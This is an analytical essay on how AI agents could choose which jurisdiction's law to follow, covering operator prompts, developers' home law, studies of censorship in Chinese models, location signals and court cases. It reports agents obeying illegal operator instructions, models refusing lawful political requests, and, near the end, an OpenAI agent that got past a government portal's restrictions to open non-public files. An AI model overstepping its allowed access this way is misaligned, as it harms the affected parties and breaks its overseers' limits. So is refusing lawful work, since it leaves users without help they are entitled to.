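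In the first round, the models had no instruction to follow EU law. Euronews (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, the most compliant model, obeyed the law in 54% of the scenarios, while the least compliant, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 7%.

For the second round, Aithos wrote system prompts as a careful operator might. It named the jurisdiction, told the agent to follow EU law and the model provider's usage policy, and included the text of the relevant statutes and examples of violations, including the patterns in the scenarios. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) exceeded 39%.

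That is a poor result, given how much help the prompts contained. A real operator couldn't supply examples of every violation in advance, and an agent that had to search a database might retrieve the wrong provision. But the test was also harder than many deployments because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, the operator was telling the agent both to obey the law and to do something illegal. So the result doesn't show agents breaking the law on their own initiative. Another commenter found the conflict realistic, since a company's legal department might write the sentence about EU law while its marketing department writes the task.

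I expect the second situation to be common, but the experiment measured only which instruction the models followed in ten adversarial scenarios, not how often such conflicts arise. The tests date from mid-2026, and newer models may do better.

The scenarios were set in Europe, so the law in the prompt was the applicable one, and Aithos didn't test what happens when an operator names the wrong law. Its findings still suggest that the design may be less reliable when the named law is strict than when it is lenient. An agent has to act against its task to obey a strict law, and the models often failed to do so. Under a lenient law, such as Georgia's recording rule, the agent can comply and still finish the task.

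Aithos also examined whether models follow their own makers' usage policies. It found that no policy unambiguously allowed any of the scenarios, but models took actions that their maker's policy prohibits in 2% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 79% (Grok 4.3) of runs. These figures are less certain than the legal ones because they are the AI judges' uncorrected readings of vaguely worded policies. Most of the policies are rules for customers, like the terms above, and do not commit the company to making the model behave in any particular way. The only documents Aithos counts as such commitments are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

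### Checks outside the model

Aithos tested prompts alone, without separate software or people reviewing the agents' actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would add such a check. Each AI system would appear in a legal registry, linked to an identified person or company. Its authority would come from "smart legal instruments", legal documents whose terms have matching clauses that software can evaluate. Before each act, a checkpoint called the legal interlock would apply those clauses and issue a verdict.

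The paper illustrates this with a cross-border payment. A client's instruction and the authority it gives the agent go to the interlock, which checks them and gives a verdict. If the verdict allows the payment, the agent presents its authority to the receiving bank. The bank's software compares that authority with the agent's signed record in the registry, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim alone. A record of the verdict then goes back to the system that manages the agent. If the client later withdraws the authority, the bank's checkpoint refuses further dealings once the withdrawal reaches it or the agent's credential expires.

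The receiving bank learns the governing law from what the agent presents and from any documents the two sides have signed, and checks these against seals in the registry. Each country could run its own registry, with records that software elsewhere could verify. The seals can show that the parties signed a document naming Georgia law and that nobody has altered it since, but not that Georgia law governs what the agent does to a third person.

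A smart legal instrument can also carry a "legal context clause", which has the interlock apply the legislation, regulations and court decisions relevant to the context of each act, as they stand at that moment, regardless of which law the operator prefers. Governing law and legal context differ in roughly the way that courts distinguish contracts from regulation. An operator that entered Georgia for both would be treating a regulation as if it were a contract term.

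The architecture is still a proposal. Its protocol for presenting an agent's authority has no detailed technical specification yet, and the paper lists empirical validation as an open question. The paper also lists participants outside the framework as a limitation. A bank can install software that checks an agent's authority before dealing with it, but someone who answers the phone at home in Germany doesn't have that software.

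### Whether operators should have the choice

One good reason to let operators choose the law is that they know their own legal situation. A company knows where it is established, which licenses it holds and which regulators supervise it, and it can pay a lawyer once to write instructions that cover thousands of tasks. The model often has little information beyond the prompt and the request. A hospital's agent, for example, would do better with the hospital's account of the medical-privacy rules it works under than with a guess based on the language of the conversation.

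The operator usually writes the prompt before it knows what the task will be. The Georgia company may have expected only calls within Georgia, and the list with 50 people in Germany came later, from a user in New York. Even an honest operator with good lawyers could make this mistake. The operator could guard against it with a conditional instruction, such as "use the German rule for calls to Germany". This would work, but the location of the person called would then determine which law applies, and the operator would only supply the rules. The operator could also tell the agent to stop and ask whenever a task involves a place the prompt doesn't cover. In the example, the agent would make 150 calls without an announcement and hold back the other 50 until someone answered its question.

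Operators' liability is another argument for letting them choose the law. Courts can already hold operators responsible for harm that their agents cause, and Anthropic's terms put much of the remaining risk on them. A company that must pay for a wrong choice has a reason to choose carefully. It also seems unfair to hold an operator responsible for an agent's conduct while denying it control over the rules the agent follows.

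This incentive depends on how likely a claim is. People who don't know that an agent recorded them won't sue, and those who find out may not think it worth pursuing a company in Georgia. An operator could therefore name the law that would cost it least given who is likely to complain, or deliberately pick a lax one. Its agent would obey that law perfectly, but the operator would have made the calculation that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to keep out of agents when they warned about AI henchmen, and would have made it once, for all of the agent's tasks. This problem is partly offset by the evidence that a written instruction leaves. If a case reached court, a prompt containing the instruction "apply Georgia law to all calls, including calls to Germany" would make it hard for the company to claim that it never considered the matter.

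Operators can also update a prompt or database much faster than a developer can retrain a model. After the Supreme Court of California decided *Kearney*, a company using such an agent could have changed the agent's instructions for calls to California that afternoon. A model trained on the old practice might have continued to follow it until the developer corrected the model. But an operator can loosen a rule as quickly as tighten it, and outsiders may never notice. Keeping dated records of each change, as the Autonomy Under Law Architecture would, makes a loosened rule easier to detect afterwards, at least for anyone with access to the records.

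The hardest objection to answer is that the people an agent affects have no say in the operator's choice of law. OpenAI gives operators broad latitude partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. Competition may protect users, who can switch to another operator, but a person whom the agent calls and records is not a customer and can't switch. Competition also won't necessarily favor an operator that protects this person, since users may prefer an agent that skips the awkward announcement that the call is being recorded.

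Defenders of operator choice can correctly reply that affected people would have no say if the developer chose the law either, and that the operator's choice takes away none of their legal rights. But those rights are of little use to someone who never learns about the recording. A law-following agent is meant to prevent violations, and in this case it would prevent none.

A developer could answer much of this objection by letting operators add restrictions but not remove any. The Georgia company could then tell its agent to announce every recording, but it couldn't authorize secret recording where the applicable law forbids it. OpenAI's ranking already works roughly this way on paper, because its rule on applicable laws overrides the operator's instructions. Whether that protects the 50 people in Germany depends on which connecting factors the model considers. If it considers only where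 the operator and user are, the agent will still record those 50 people without telling them.

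## Designs that train in the developer's home law

A developer that doesn't want operators to choose the law can train the agent to follow one country's or state's law in every product, so no system prompt needs to mention it. A developer in California could deliberately train its model to obey California law wherever the model is used. It could also do this without noticing, because the people who write the model's rules, rate its answers and approve its release mostly know the law where they live.

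### How a national law gets into a model

A model usually first learns language and facts from a huge amount of text. The developer then shapes its behavior with example answers and ratings. A rule from the developer's home law can enter at any of these stages.

Written rules are the most visible way for a developer's home law to enter training. OpenAI intended its first Model Spec, published in 2024, as a guide for the researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that makes highly rated answers more likely. The document illustrated its rule on applicable laws with a user who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting. Raters anywhere would want the model to refuse that. But they might disagree about a request to record a phone call secretly, which a rater in California could mark down as illegal and a rater in Georgia could approve. From a rating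 alone, the model learns which answer was better, but not why, or which state's law the rater had in mind.

A developer can also train on examples of refusals, and it may not need many. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba on a set of 1,000 examples that included censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers in the set, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on math, science and reasoning tests hardly changed. It also censored other sensitive Chinese topics that the examples didn't cover. The model may already have had some of this tendency because a Chinese company made it. Still, a few dozen examples written by a company's lawyers could plausibly teach a model a rule about recording calls, and ordinary benchmark scores wouldn't reveal it.

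Legal review before release can make the trained rule stricter than the law, because an unnecessary refusal usually harms a company less than a violation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, offer this as one possible explanation for their results with Chinese-developed models. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government and concentrate on posts that could help people organize. But the models refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone, even though three of the four models correctly labeled 95% of such requests as involving no mobilization when asked only to classify them.

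The original training text can also carry a state's influence, even if the developer is based elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), a paper in *Nature* found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably did not intend this.

### Why the rule travels and goes unnoticed

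Training stores what a model has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Every copy of the weights contains the home rule, whether it runs in San Francisco or Munich. A filter, by contrast, is separate software that a company runs around the model to block certain questions or answers, so it affects only that company's service. An article in the online journal Just Security points out that nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If California repealed its recording rule, old copies of a California-trained agent would keep announcing that calls are being recorded.

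Later training can remove a home rule, sometimes by accident. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model, also released six smaller models distilled from R1, meaning they were trained on its output. Naseh and colleagues gave these models 10,030 questions that R1 censors, and none of the six censored more than 0.3% of them. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it answered that there was. The US company Perplexity removed R1's censorship deliberately, by retraining the model with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. An operator that has the weights can do the same if it has the skill and money, but one that rents access to a hosted model usually can't.

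Someone first has to notice the rule, though, and the agent may not help. If nothing in training labeled the rule as Californian, the agent may present it as ethics, company policy or the law in general. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, found an example when it tested ten commercial models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Some models refused to write a protest flyer against Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but wrote one against Donald Trump or King Charles without mentioning any such policy.

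A more reliable method is to compare models from different countries. Naseh and colleagues call a refusal "global" if other companies' models also refuse and "local" if only the tested model does. But their three reference models all came from US companies, so a refusal that reflected only American law would count as global. It becomes easier to mistake a few countries' laws for universal standards as those countries dominate more of AI development.

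### China's content duties

China is the best-documented case because its government has told companies in writing what their models may not produce. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), summarize the main duties:

- Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.
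- Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China before the public release of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people.
- Article 21 applies the penalties in China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

Companies must use lawful training data and prevent illegal content by screening output and retraining models. A company could meet a rule about output with a filter alone, but the retraining requirement means it must change the model itself.

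Pan and Xu cite reports that the regulator's audits focused on how often models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions. In a 2025 enforcement campaign, BaiChuan tightened its standards for collecting data from the web, while other companies improved the software that blocks sensitive content. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

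### Studies of Chinese-developed models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. For questions in Chinese, refusal rates were about 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. No American model exceeded 3%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general differences in quality or training data are unlikely to explain all of it.

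ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the Chinese models, was also the only one whose version predated the Interim Measures. That fits the idea that the law caused the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it was less restrictive. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

The models sometimes gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Users are less likely to notice a false answer than a refusal, which at least lets them know to look elsewhere.

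Liu and colleagues designed a sharper test. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition or writing about a policy. Each request had three versions that differed only in the cities and government named. One version was set in China, another in a foreign democracy and the third in a fictional place. The refusal rates in English were:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
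|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight (one US, one Chinese) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the petition was in China. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain this gap. In a broader comparison, Chinese-developed models seemed stricter than American ones on harmful political requests in particular, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two permissive American models.

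These results also show that a home rule can be limited by subject. The Chinese-developed models mostly applied the restriction to Chinese politics, though they did so for users anywhere. If they had applied it to politics in every country, they would have refused the Canadian petition too.

### Trained refusals or filters?

Neither study shows how much of the effect is in the model's weights. Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, which can include the provider's own filters. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's content review as refusals, so their figures combine filtering with the model's own refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit of DeepSeek-R1, documents this kind of filtering. It put 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's API, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

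Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested the filters on five Chinese chatbot websites. In March 2025 they entered 80 sensitive questions on each site, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and intercepted the data that the sites sent back. Of the 240 versions, Baidu's site blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. In one exchange with Qwen, the answer to "Who is the leader of China?" correctly named Xi Jinping and reached the user's computer, but the page then replaced it with a content warning. The model had not been trained to refuse this question, so someone who ran the same weights elsewhere would have received the answer.

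R1 provides the clearest evidence of a restriction in the weights. Naseh and colleagues report that it still refuses when people run the model privately. They selected 10,030 questions that R1 censors, so this set can't be used to measure how often it refuses. They also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics. They drew the topics from material that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary use. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that they ran through Microsoft's cloud, censored 13% of the 10,030 questions. Most of its censored answers were stock statements favorable to China, which a filter that only blocks answers wouldn't produce.

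The language of a prompt can affect how often a model applies its developer's home restrictions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. With such a model, a Chinese speaker in Singapore would meet China's restrictions more often than an English speaker in Beijing. Language would then act as a connecting factor that no legislature chose. In the models Liu and colleagues tested, however, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because the models more often deflected requests in Chinese without openly refusing. The effect of language therefore seems to depend on the model and on what researchers count as a refusal.

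Some evidence comes from a second country. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused to answer a very high share of questions in Russian about political figures. Some of these refusals may only mean that a model didn't recognize the person.

### Do US-developed models carry American law?

The Oversight Board's study offers the closest comparison for US-developed models, and its results don't resemble American law. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models, eight of them American, to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and the other five do not. The Board used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with their extra filters off, so the results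 reflect the models more closely than a test of a chatbot website would. It did not run downloaded weights.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
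| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |

American law strongly protects criticism of foreign rulers, so it can't explain why American models refused to write these texts. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The refusals resemble obedience to the law of the place being criticized, but Taiwan protects political speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. The two Claude models had the highest refusal rates for Taiwan. A general wariness of sensitive topics may explain part of this.

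General safety rules can produce a similar pattern. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) studied refusals from July to September 2025 and found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged Chinese sensitive topics more than any other category, most often for violence. A question about a massacre involves violence, so the tool may flag it regardless of the developer's view of Chinese censorship. Some newer models don't show this pattern. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests based on factual criticism of China and 70% of benign requests.

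All these tests concern political speech, where American law restricts little. A better test of American home law would use conduct that the United States restricts more than other countries do. For example, an agent trained on American assumptions might refuse to order beer for a 19-year-old in Germany, who may legally drink it. No such study seems to have been published on alcohol, copyright or drugs. Models may also default to American law when someone asks a legal question without naming a place, but that is a mistake about which law applies and doesn't necessarily come from a rule about what the agent may do.

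The evidence that developers' home law shapes their models is good for Chinese political restrictions and weak for anything else. Even the Chinese evidence is mostly about what models will write, and an agent's refusal to move money or record a call could depend on different training.

### The 200 calls under California law

The developer in the telephone example is in California, where recording a call requires everyone's consent. An agent trained to follow that rule announces the recording on all 200 calls, although no one on them is in California. The 50 people in Germany get the protection German law gives them, but only because the two rules happen to agree. The 150 people in New York hear an announcement that New York doesn't require, and some may hang up.

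This assumes that the agent learned the rule without its territorial limits, which exclude these calls. A model trained on examples such as "announce the recording" may not have learned where the obligation stops, and could easily apply it everywhere. If the developer were in Georgia and had trained in Georgia's rule, the same process would produce an agent that secretly recorded all 200 calls, as an agent does when its operator names Georgia law. The people called would gain or lose protection depending on where the developer was based, though they had probably never heard of it.

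### Arguments for and against home law

A developer that trains in only its home country's law answers to one legislature. Voters in that country can press to change a bad law, and its courts can enforce the law against the company. The developer already has lawyers who know this law, and they can review one set of rules instead of two hundred. An American company that tried to train in the law of every country would make many mistakes, and few of its staff could spot them.

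Predictability is another advantage. The agent should treat a recording request the same way in Lagos as in Los Angeles, so an operator can test its behavior once. This works only if the developer publishes the rule and trains the agent to follow it without affecting other behavior. The Chinese cases suggest that trained restrictions can spread well beyond their purpose. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Just Security also reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on politically sensitive topics. An operator that bought the model to write software would be unlikely to test for this.

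The strongest practical argument for training in home law is that the agent doesn't rely on a jurisdiction setting that someone could falsify. A user in New York can't get a laxer rule by claiming to be elsewhere, and an operator can't get one by editing a prompt. However, any fixed rule has this advantage, including one copied from the strictest country, and the developer could still move to a lenient state.

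The main objection to these designs is that they apply a law to people abroad who had no part in making it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that law can lag behind social change, reflect the biases of dominant groups and overlook transnational settings. These problems are worse when an agent applies the law abroad. A person in Munich can't campaign against California's recording rule and may not know that the agent is following it. Most leading developers are based in a few places, whose legislatures would in effect regulate agents around the world. Some of those legislatures also pass repressive laws.

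If the developer's home law is stricter than the applicable law, the agent refuses lawful requests, such as a request for help with a petition that is legal where the user lives. If home law is more lenient, the agent breaks the law of the place where it acts. A developer could avoid the second problem by letting operators add restrictions, but operators would have to realize that the restrictions were needed.

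Disclosure would help with both. The Oversight Board recommends that companies tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer, and name the jurisdiction and the restriction. Since a model's account of its reasons is unreliable, the developer would do better to publish a list of the rules it trained in and the laws they came from, though it can list only the rules it knows about.

The case for training in home law is strongest when the law binds the developer itself. If American sanctions forbid a company to provide its service to someone, the company has good reason to train its agent to refuse that person, wherever the request comes from. This argument doesn't cover recording a call, because that is the operator's or user's act.

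## Designs that follow the law of the user's or the affected person's location

A developer could train its agent to ignore where both companies are and follow the law of the place where either the user or the affected person is. In the telephone example, the user is in New York, so an agent that follows the law of the user's location records all 200 calls without announcing it. An agent that follows the law of the affected person's location announces the recording on the 50 calls to Germany but not on the other 150.

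Only the second rule protects the people in Germany under German law without adding an announcement that New York doesn't require. It is also harder to apply, because an agent usually knows much more about its user than about a stranger.

### What each rule is good for

An agent that follows the user's law behaves roughly like a human assistant working in the same place as the user. The user can look up that law, may be able to vote on it, and is probably used to living under it. The rule works well when a task affects mainly the user. For example, whether someone may gamble online or order a medicine without a prescription depends largely on where that person is, so the companies' home laws are a poor guide.

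Following the law of the user's location works badly when the task affects someone else. The affected person's location is usually closer to what courts use to choose the law, as under Rome II and in *Kearney*. That person also has no contract with anyone involved, so the law where they live is often their only protection.

Following the law where the affected person is doesn't release the user from the law where the user is. Suppose a user in California, where everyone on a call must consent to being recorded, asks the agent to call someone in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough. An agent that applied only Georgia law would record secretly, and the user might well be breaking California law by having it do so. A rule based only on the user's location or only on the affected person's therefore leaves out a law that could apply.

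"Location" is also ambiguous. A New Yorker on holiday in Munich is present in Germany but still lives in New York. German criminal law covers what she does there, but her tax residence and many of her consumer rights stay the same. A design has to specify whether it means presence or residence, and the right choice may differ between areas of law.

### How an agent could tell where its user is

Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could draw on real-time geolocation data, information about the user or deployer, and agreements that name a jurisdiction. For the user, a developer or operator could combine several signals:

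| Signal | What it indicates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) | Where the connection appears to be | A company network or a virtual private network (VPN) can make it appear to be in another country, and a roaming phone often seems to be at home |
| Account country | Where the user claimed to live at sign-up | People move or travel without updating it |
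| Billing address | Where the person paying gets bills | An employer or relative elsewhere may be paying |
| Device location | Where the phone or computer is, sometimes to within a few meters | The user can refuse permission, and many agents run on servers with no access to the user's device |
| The user's own statement | Where the user claims to be | It may be out of date, mistaken or false |

An IP address contains no location, so software looks it up in databases that companies build to match blocks of addresses to places. In *IP Geolocation Databases: Unreliable?* (2011), Poese, Uhlig and colleagues checked several of these databases against the records of a large European internet provider. They concluded that the databases could reasonably be said to identify the right country, but certainly not the right city.

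Knowing the country is enough for some tasks, but an agent recording calls in the United States also needs to know the state, because the consent rule varies by state. In Philadelphia, Pennsylvania law requires everyone on the call to consent. Across the Delaware River in Camden, New Jersey law requires only one party's consent.

A database may also return a precise location when it has only a vague one. The journalist Kashmir Hill reported in 2016 that the company MaxMind had assigned more than 600 million IP addresses to a point near a farm in Kansas. MaxMind knew only that these addresses were in the United States, so it had used a default point near the middle of the country. People who trusted the result went to the farm looking for thieves and hackers. An agent relying on the same data would apply Kansas law to users all over the country.

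The results are worse for machines than for people's home connections. *A Look at Router Geolocation in Public and Commercial Databases* (Gharaibeh, Shah and colleagues, 2017) compared databases with the known locations of 16,586 addresses belonging to routers, the devices that pass traffic between networks. It found the databases unreliable for locating routers, with room for improvement even at the country level. *How to Catch When Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used signal travel times to estimate the locations of 2,269 servers offered by seven VPN and proxy services. About a third were definitely not in the advertised country and another third might not have been, but the databases tended to agree with the advertised locations.

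These studies don't give an error rate for 2026, because they are old and the databases have changed since. But the causes of the errors remain, and agents add another. When an operator connects its product to a model through an API, the developer may receive only the address of the operator's server. A user in New York could then appear to be at a data center in Virginia unless the operator passes on her location.

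### Finding out where a stranger is

Most of these signals are missing for an affected person, who has no account and whose device isn't connected to the agent. The agent may have the person's phone number, postal address, web domain or email signature, but some of these don't reliably show where the person is. A German mobile number still works when its owner is in New York, and Americans often keep their old area code after moving to another state. A domain ending in ".de" points to Germany but doesn't establish that the business or its server is there.

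Asking the person where they are is often the best method. The agent can begin a call without recording, ask, and then look up the rule. This takes only a few seconds, but some people will find the question odd, and if the agent has to ask something, it might as well ask for permission to record. For an action with no conversation, such as a bank transfer or a change to someone's database, the agent may have nobody to ask in time.

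An agent that collects everyone's location in order to obey their laws also creates a record of where strangers are, which can itself require a justification under data-protection law. A sensible design would look up only as much location detail as the decision needs, usually the country or state, and delete it afterwards.

### Checking each action

A product could determine the user's location once, at login, and keep it for the whole session. This is mostly adequate for a film service but too coarse for an agent, because one task can involve people and computers in several countries. Kolt and colleagues therefore expect AI systems to determine the jurisdiction for a given decision or action.

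Here is how part of the telephone task might go, with a few steps added:

| Step | Where the affected people are | What an agent that follows their law must check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the contact list, which is on a server in Ireland | New York and Germany | Rules on using these people's details |
| 2. Calls a woman in Buffalo and records the call | New York | New York's recording rule |
| 3. Calls a man in Munich | Germany | Germany's recording rule, before recording starts |
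| 4. Adds the man's colleague in Vienna to the call at his request | Germany and Austria | Austria's recording rule, before the colleague joins |
| 5. Sends the recording to a transcription company in India | Germany and Austria | Rules on giving a recording to someone else |
| 6. Publishes a summary that quotes the calls | New York, Germany and Austria, plus readers anywhere | Rules on publishing private remarks |

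An agent that follows the user's law applies New York law at every step, so it would need to check the location only once, at login, as long as the user stayed in New York. An agent that follows the affected person's law can't use one location throughout. If it fixed the location at step 2, it would secretly record the man in Munich, and if it fixed it at step 3, it would make unnecessary announcements on later calls to New York. At step 4, the applicable law changes in the middle of a call.

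In the example of the servers in Ireland and the company in India, an agent following either rule would consider only where people are and miss some laws that depend on where a company stores or processes data. It would also need to know the server's location, at least for data protection and export controls.

The agent can save time by not treating every step as a new legal problem. It needs a check before placing a call, sending a file, spending money or changing someone else's records, but normally not before drafting a sentence or sorting a list. It can also reuse Germany's recording rule for all 50 calls, provided it still confirms that each person is in Germany.

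The same distinction matters when an agent delegates work. If the main agent tells a sub-agent that the jurisdiction is New York, the sub-agent will wrongly apply New York law to every call to someone in Germany. The main agent could instead tell it to follow the law of the place where the person being called is located, which would let the sub-agent work out the jurisdiction for each call.

### Three internet cases

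Courts faced a similar problem when websites became available everywhere at once. A national court could order a company to obey the local rule either for local visitors only or for all visitors worldwide.

In 2000, the French anti-racism league LICRA and a union of Jewish students sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia in its online auctions, and French criminal law prohibited displaying such objects. Yahoo replied that it had no reliable way to identify French visitors. Three court-appointed experts estimated that IP addresses would identify about 70% of users in France, and that asking people to declare their nationality could raise the total to nearly 90%. AOL's customers were one source of error because their connections appeared to come from Virginia. That November, the court gave Yahoo three months to block access from France, with a penalty of 100,000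 francs for each day of delay.

The order dealt only with access from France. Yahoo nevertheless removed most of the items for everyone in early 2001, for reasons it described as unrelated. It also asked a US court to declare the French order unenforceable in the United States. A federal district judge agreed in 2001 on free-speech grounds. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case by six votes to five, without a majority ruling on free speech.

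*Google v CNIL* (2019) concerned people's right to have a search engine remove certain links from the results for their name. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide. The EU Court of Justice held that EU law didn't require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the links from the versions for all EU member states and, where necessary, take measures that prevented or seriously discouraged people in the EU from reaching them through other versions. The requirement was therefore limited to the EU as a whole, rather than to France. National authorities could still order worldwide removal in a suitable case under their own law. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

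The third case began with the stabbing of a bishop in a Sydney church in April 2024. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X Corp to remove 65 posts with video of the attack. X blocked them for users in Australia but left them up elsewhere, and the Commissioner objected that Australians could get around the block with a VPN. The Federal Court temporarily ordered X to hide the posts worldwide, but on May 13 Justice Kennett refused to extend the order. The statute required "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and in his view these didn't include deciding what people in every other country could see. The Commissioner dropped the case in June, before a final judgment, and in practice the Australian rule applied only within Australia.

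In all three cases, the courts accepted an imperfect geographic limit, or at least preferred it to imposing one country's rule on the world. This is encouraging for an agent that relies on imperfect location signals. The courts also looked at where the viewer was when the content appeared, which fits a rule based on the affected person's location better than one based on the company's.

The comparison is less useful for some things agents do. A website can show different versions to visitors in Paris and Chicago and correct a mistake the next day, but a recorded call or a bank transfer happens once. Publishing is harder still, because an agent that posts on someone else's website, as in step 6, generally can't control which countries its readers are in. If every reader counts as an affected person, the agent has to consider the laws of nearly every country for one post. A workable design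 would probably count only people whom the post names or targets.

### Refusing service by region

Developers already use location more bluntly, by not offering a product in some places. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms for UK residents, since replaced, required users to comply with a policy listing supported countries and regions. The company could reject subscription orders from people in countries where it didn't offer the service. Different versions of the terms applied depending on where the consumer lived. Developers can also impose geographic limits quickly. After Italy's data-protection authority objected to ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored access about four weeks later.

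Some limits depend on facts other than where the user is. Meta's 2024 license for its Llama 3.2 models did not let individuals living in the EU or companies based there use the versions that process images, but it let end users in the EU use products containing those versions. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies whose majority owners are in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate.

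A developer that refuses service in a country doesn't have to teach the model that country's law. Refusing may be reasonable if the developer can't comply with the law or finds it unacceptable. However, people there lose the service, and those who disguise their location get an agent that nobody prepared for local rules.

Regional limits also apply only to customers, not to the people an agent affects. If the developer in the telephone example refused customers in Germany, the user in New York could still have the agent call the 50 people there. The agent may have the least information about the law in regions where its developer sells nothing.

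### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

To test what the agent could do, OpenAI's researchers asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. Public statistics were supposed to be enough for the task. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body. It then got past the Medicare portal's restrictions and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the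 agent had seen patient records. The portal holds combined statistics, and individual claims are kept in separate systems, as Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains.

Some accounts date the intrusion to June 18 and others to June 19, and both can be right. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in California.

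Nobody seems to have told the agent which country's law to follow. Its task referred to Victoria, an Australian state, so a check on each action could easily have identified the country. The server belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, so the affected party's law was Australian. OpenAI had trained the agent, deployed it and given it the task, which made OpenAI the developer, operator and user. A rule based on the user's location would presumably have selected the law of California and the United States.

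The choice between them would have made little difference here, because both countries prohibit breaking into computers. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and there is no sign that it checked its actions against any country's law. The incident is therefore weak evidence about which location a design should use. It is much stronger evidence that an agent can start with a harmless research question and, within hours or less, do something that a foreign government regards as an intrusion.

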